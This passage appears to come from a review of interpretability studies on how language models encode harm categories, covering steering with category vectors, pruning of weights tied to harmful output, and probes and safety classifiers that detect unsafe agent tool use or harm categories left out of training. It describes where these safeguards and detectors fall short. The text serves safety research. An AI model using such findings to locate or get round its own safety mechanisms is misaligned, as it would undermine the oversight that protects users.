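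Some of this structure existed before training, at random initialisation. The directions already separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions with a very high AUC, so they must have relied on differences in wording or format. When the researchers rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the AUC at this stage fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. Privacy may therefore differ from the other categories partly because of how the dataset's privacy questions are written.

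### The effect of category remainders

Park and colleagues tested whether anything harmful remains in a category's vector after the general part is removed. They used Shah and colleagues' taxonomy of 11 categories with five subcategories each, but collected 100 matched pairs per category. They computed the general vector from another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories, and ran the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

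They then added each remainder to the activations while the models processed harmless instructions. In one test, the models had to answer whether the instruction could cause harm, and in the other they had to respond to it.

In all three models, the remainders for hate and adult content made harmless instructions seem harmful more often than the other remainders did. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for the other five categories, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect. These five may mostly represent a subject, with the general direction representing the harm itself.

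The researchers ranked the categories by the size of these effects in each model and compared the rankings using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the categories have the same order in both models, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Models compared | Rank correlation, judged harmful | Rank correlation, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
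| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The agreement on harmfulness is strong for models from three developers. Similar pretraining data could explain it, but all three models also received the same kinds of prompt pairs, so some of the agreement could reflect how the researchers wrote the pairs for each category.

In Qwen, a larger rise in harmfulness judgments did not always bring more refusals. The hate remainder raised the share of harmless instructions that Qwen judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, but made Qwen refuse 7.1%. These results support Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

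A remainder's effect in these results may be very different from its effect in an ordinary prompt, because Park and colleagues scaled every remainder to the same fraction of the general vector's length. They used 0.25 for Gemma and Llama, and 0.6 for Qwen, on which the lower strength had little effect. In the two-dimensional example, the fraud remainder has a length of 1, which scaling would increase to 1.25 at the lower strength and 3 at the higher one. A category with a tiny remainder could therefore have a large effect in the experiment but almost none in an ordinary prompt.

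The selection of prompts also limits what the study can show about unlisted harms. The researchers kept a pair of prompts only if the model refused the harmful one and answered the harmless one. This excluded harmful requests that the model failed to recognise, which matter most for coverage.

A third test showed that the general and specific parts interact. Adding a remainder at one layer usually increased the activations' alignment with the general harm direction in later layers, and did so more than adding a random direction. The remainder and the general direction are at right angles only at the layer where the researchers separated them. A model may therefore build up a general harm signal from signs of a specific harm, much as it does from individual words.

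### Weights shared across kinds of harm

A model's activations change with every prompt, but its weights stay fixed after training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They estimated how much each weight contributed to such answers, then set the weights that contributed most to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

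Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the models' weights (40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model) greatly reduced harmful output under conditions in which the unmodified models produced it. The models kept most of their general abilities but followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about financial advice. The extra refusals do not explain the whole reduction, because harmful output also fell sharply when the researchers prevented refusals.

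Changing the weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even with overlapping examples removed. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while the overlap between a harmful category and trivia questions was close to zero. The effect transferred between categories more completely than Zou and colleagues found when they trained models to resist one category at a time.

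The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The weights for recognising, explaining, refusing and producing harm were largely separate. A shared mechanism for writing harmful text therefore does not imply a shared one for detecting it. The shared writing mechanism is more relevant to safeguards built into a language model, since a change that disrupts one kind of harmful answer may disrupt others that nobody listed.

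The separation between harmful output and ordinary abilities was clearer in models that had had safety training. In Olmo 3, it grew gradually during training and extended beyond refusal only after the developers began training on preferred and rejected answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training reorganises the weights, though they acknowledge that it is hard to rule out an effect of additional training of any kind. They did not compare safety data with different levels of label detail.

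### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

Some risks may have much less in common than malware and hate speech do. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared harmful content with unsafe tool use by AI agents. Tool use can be unsafe even when no single message looks harmful, such as when an agent pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review.

To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers used 180 pairs of agent records that differed only in the description of one tool. In one pair, the safe description identifies which field takes a username and which takes a password, while the unsafe one abbreviates the names and omits the explanations. For harmful content, they used 258 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe agent response in the same scenario.

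The outputs of three existing safety classifiers distinguished the tool-use pairs no better than chance, but a direction computed from the same classifiers' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Making the same edit to a tool the agent never used had almost no effect, so the direction did not simply respond to poor documentation.

The directions for the two risks, harmful content and tool use, were almost at right angles through most layers of the general-purpose models tested. Two directions computed from separate halves of the data for one risk were very similar, so unreliable estimates don't explain the angle. But the tool-use pairs cover only missing information about a tool, and they come from a different benchmark than the harmful-content pairs. The angle could reflect these differences in the data as well as the difference in risk.

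Jiao and Anderson therefore ran another test within a single benchmark, which had 250 records of unsafe tool use, 69 of harmful content and 503 harmless ones. They removed the direction that separated all the unsafe records from the harmless ones, then trained a readout for each risk on what remained. Each readout had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 on its own risk, but between 0.30 and 0.37 on the other.

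The first range shows that each risk has a detectable component of its own. The second is partly a result of removing the shared direction. Suppose two equally large groups have the harm vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.88 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so a detector for one would work well on the other. Their shared direction is (4, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites, so a readout for the first group would rank the second below harmless records. With only two groups, this procedure tends to produce an AUC below 0.5 even if the original directions were similar.

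The test also removes the shared component, which could allow a direction for one risk to detect another. The remainders do not transfer between risks, but a real classifier would still have the shared component. In the earlier comparison, which kept that component, each direction still ranked pairs for the other risk less accurately than pairs for its own.

### Detecting an unlisted harm

The general harm vector requires no category labels, so a classifier trained on coarse labels can use it. How well the classifier detects an unlisted harm depends on how far that harm shifts activations along this vector, compared with the normal variation among harmless prompts.

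The two-dimensional example can show the size of the effect. Suppose harmless prompts average zero along every direction, scores have a standard deviation of 2 for both harmful and harmless prompts, and the cutoff gives a 1% false positive rate. Suppose also that leaving a category out of training does not change the general direction.

| Category | Recall with the general direction | Recall with the category's own direction |
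|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 88% | 89% |
| Privacy violation | 37% | 57% |

If a taxonomy left out both fraud and privacy, the general direction would catch nearly as much fraud as a detector built for it but would miss most privacy violations. Dividing fraud into 50 scams would not help catch those violations unless the new labels also changed the model's activations. Such differences between categories might explain why removing copyright from training lowered F1 so much in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, while removing fraud barely changed it. No one has measured whether copyright requests have an unusually small general component.

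Bosco and Srinivasan provide some direct evidence that a component shared across harm categories can detect a category that was left out of the training data. They left out each of the 14 BeaverTails categories in turn and tested a probe that they had trained on one model and adapted to another. The probe's AUC on the omitted categories was 1.00. Finer labels could not improve on that score, but the test may have been too easy, because BeaverTails categories overlap and the Olmo results show that even an untrained network can separate BeaverTails prompts from everyday instructions.

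A shared component that depends mainly on alarming words would tend to flag harmless requests that contain them and miss harmful requests made in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain words such as "kill". The gambling requests in Sangfor's traffic were harmful but looked ordinary.

A classifier trained on coarse labels can use different evidence for different kinds of harm. Jiao and Anderson trained a probe on safe-or-unsafe labels alone and examined which activations it used. Of 2,560 activations, 23 accounted for half of the score difference on the tool-use pairs, and 16 accounted for half on the harmful-content pairs. Each set had little effect on the scores for the other risk. The probe learned to detect both risks without labels that distinguished them, but its training data contained examples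 of both.

Fine labels could still matter when training changes the language model itself. They might strengthen the signal shared across harms, or only the parts specific to each listed category. None of these studies varied how detailed the training labels were, so they cannot show which happens. Researchers could find out by training one model with coarse labels and another with fine labels, leaving the same category of harm out of both. They would then test both models on that harm and measure how far it shifts each model's activations along its general harm direction.
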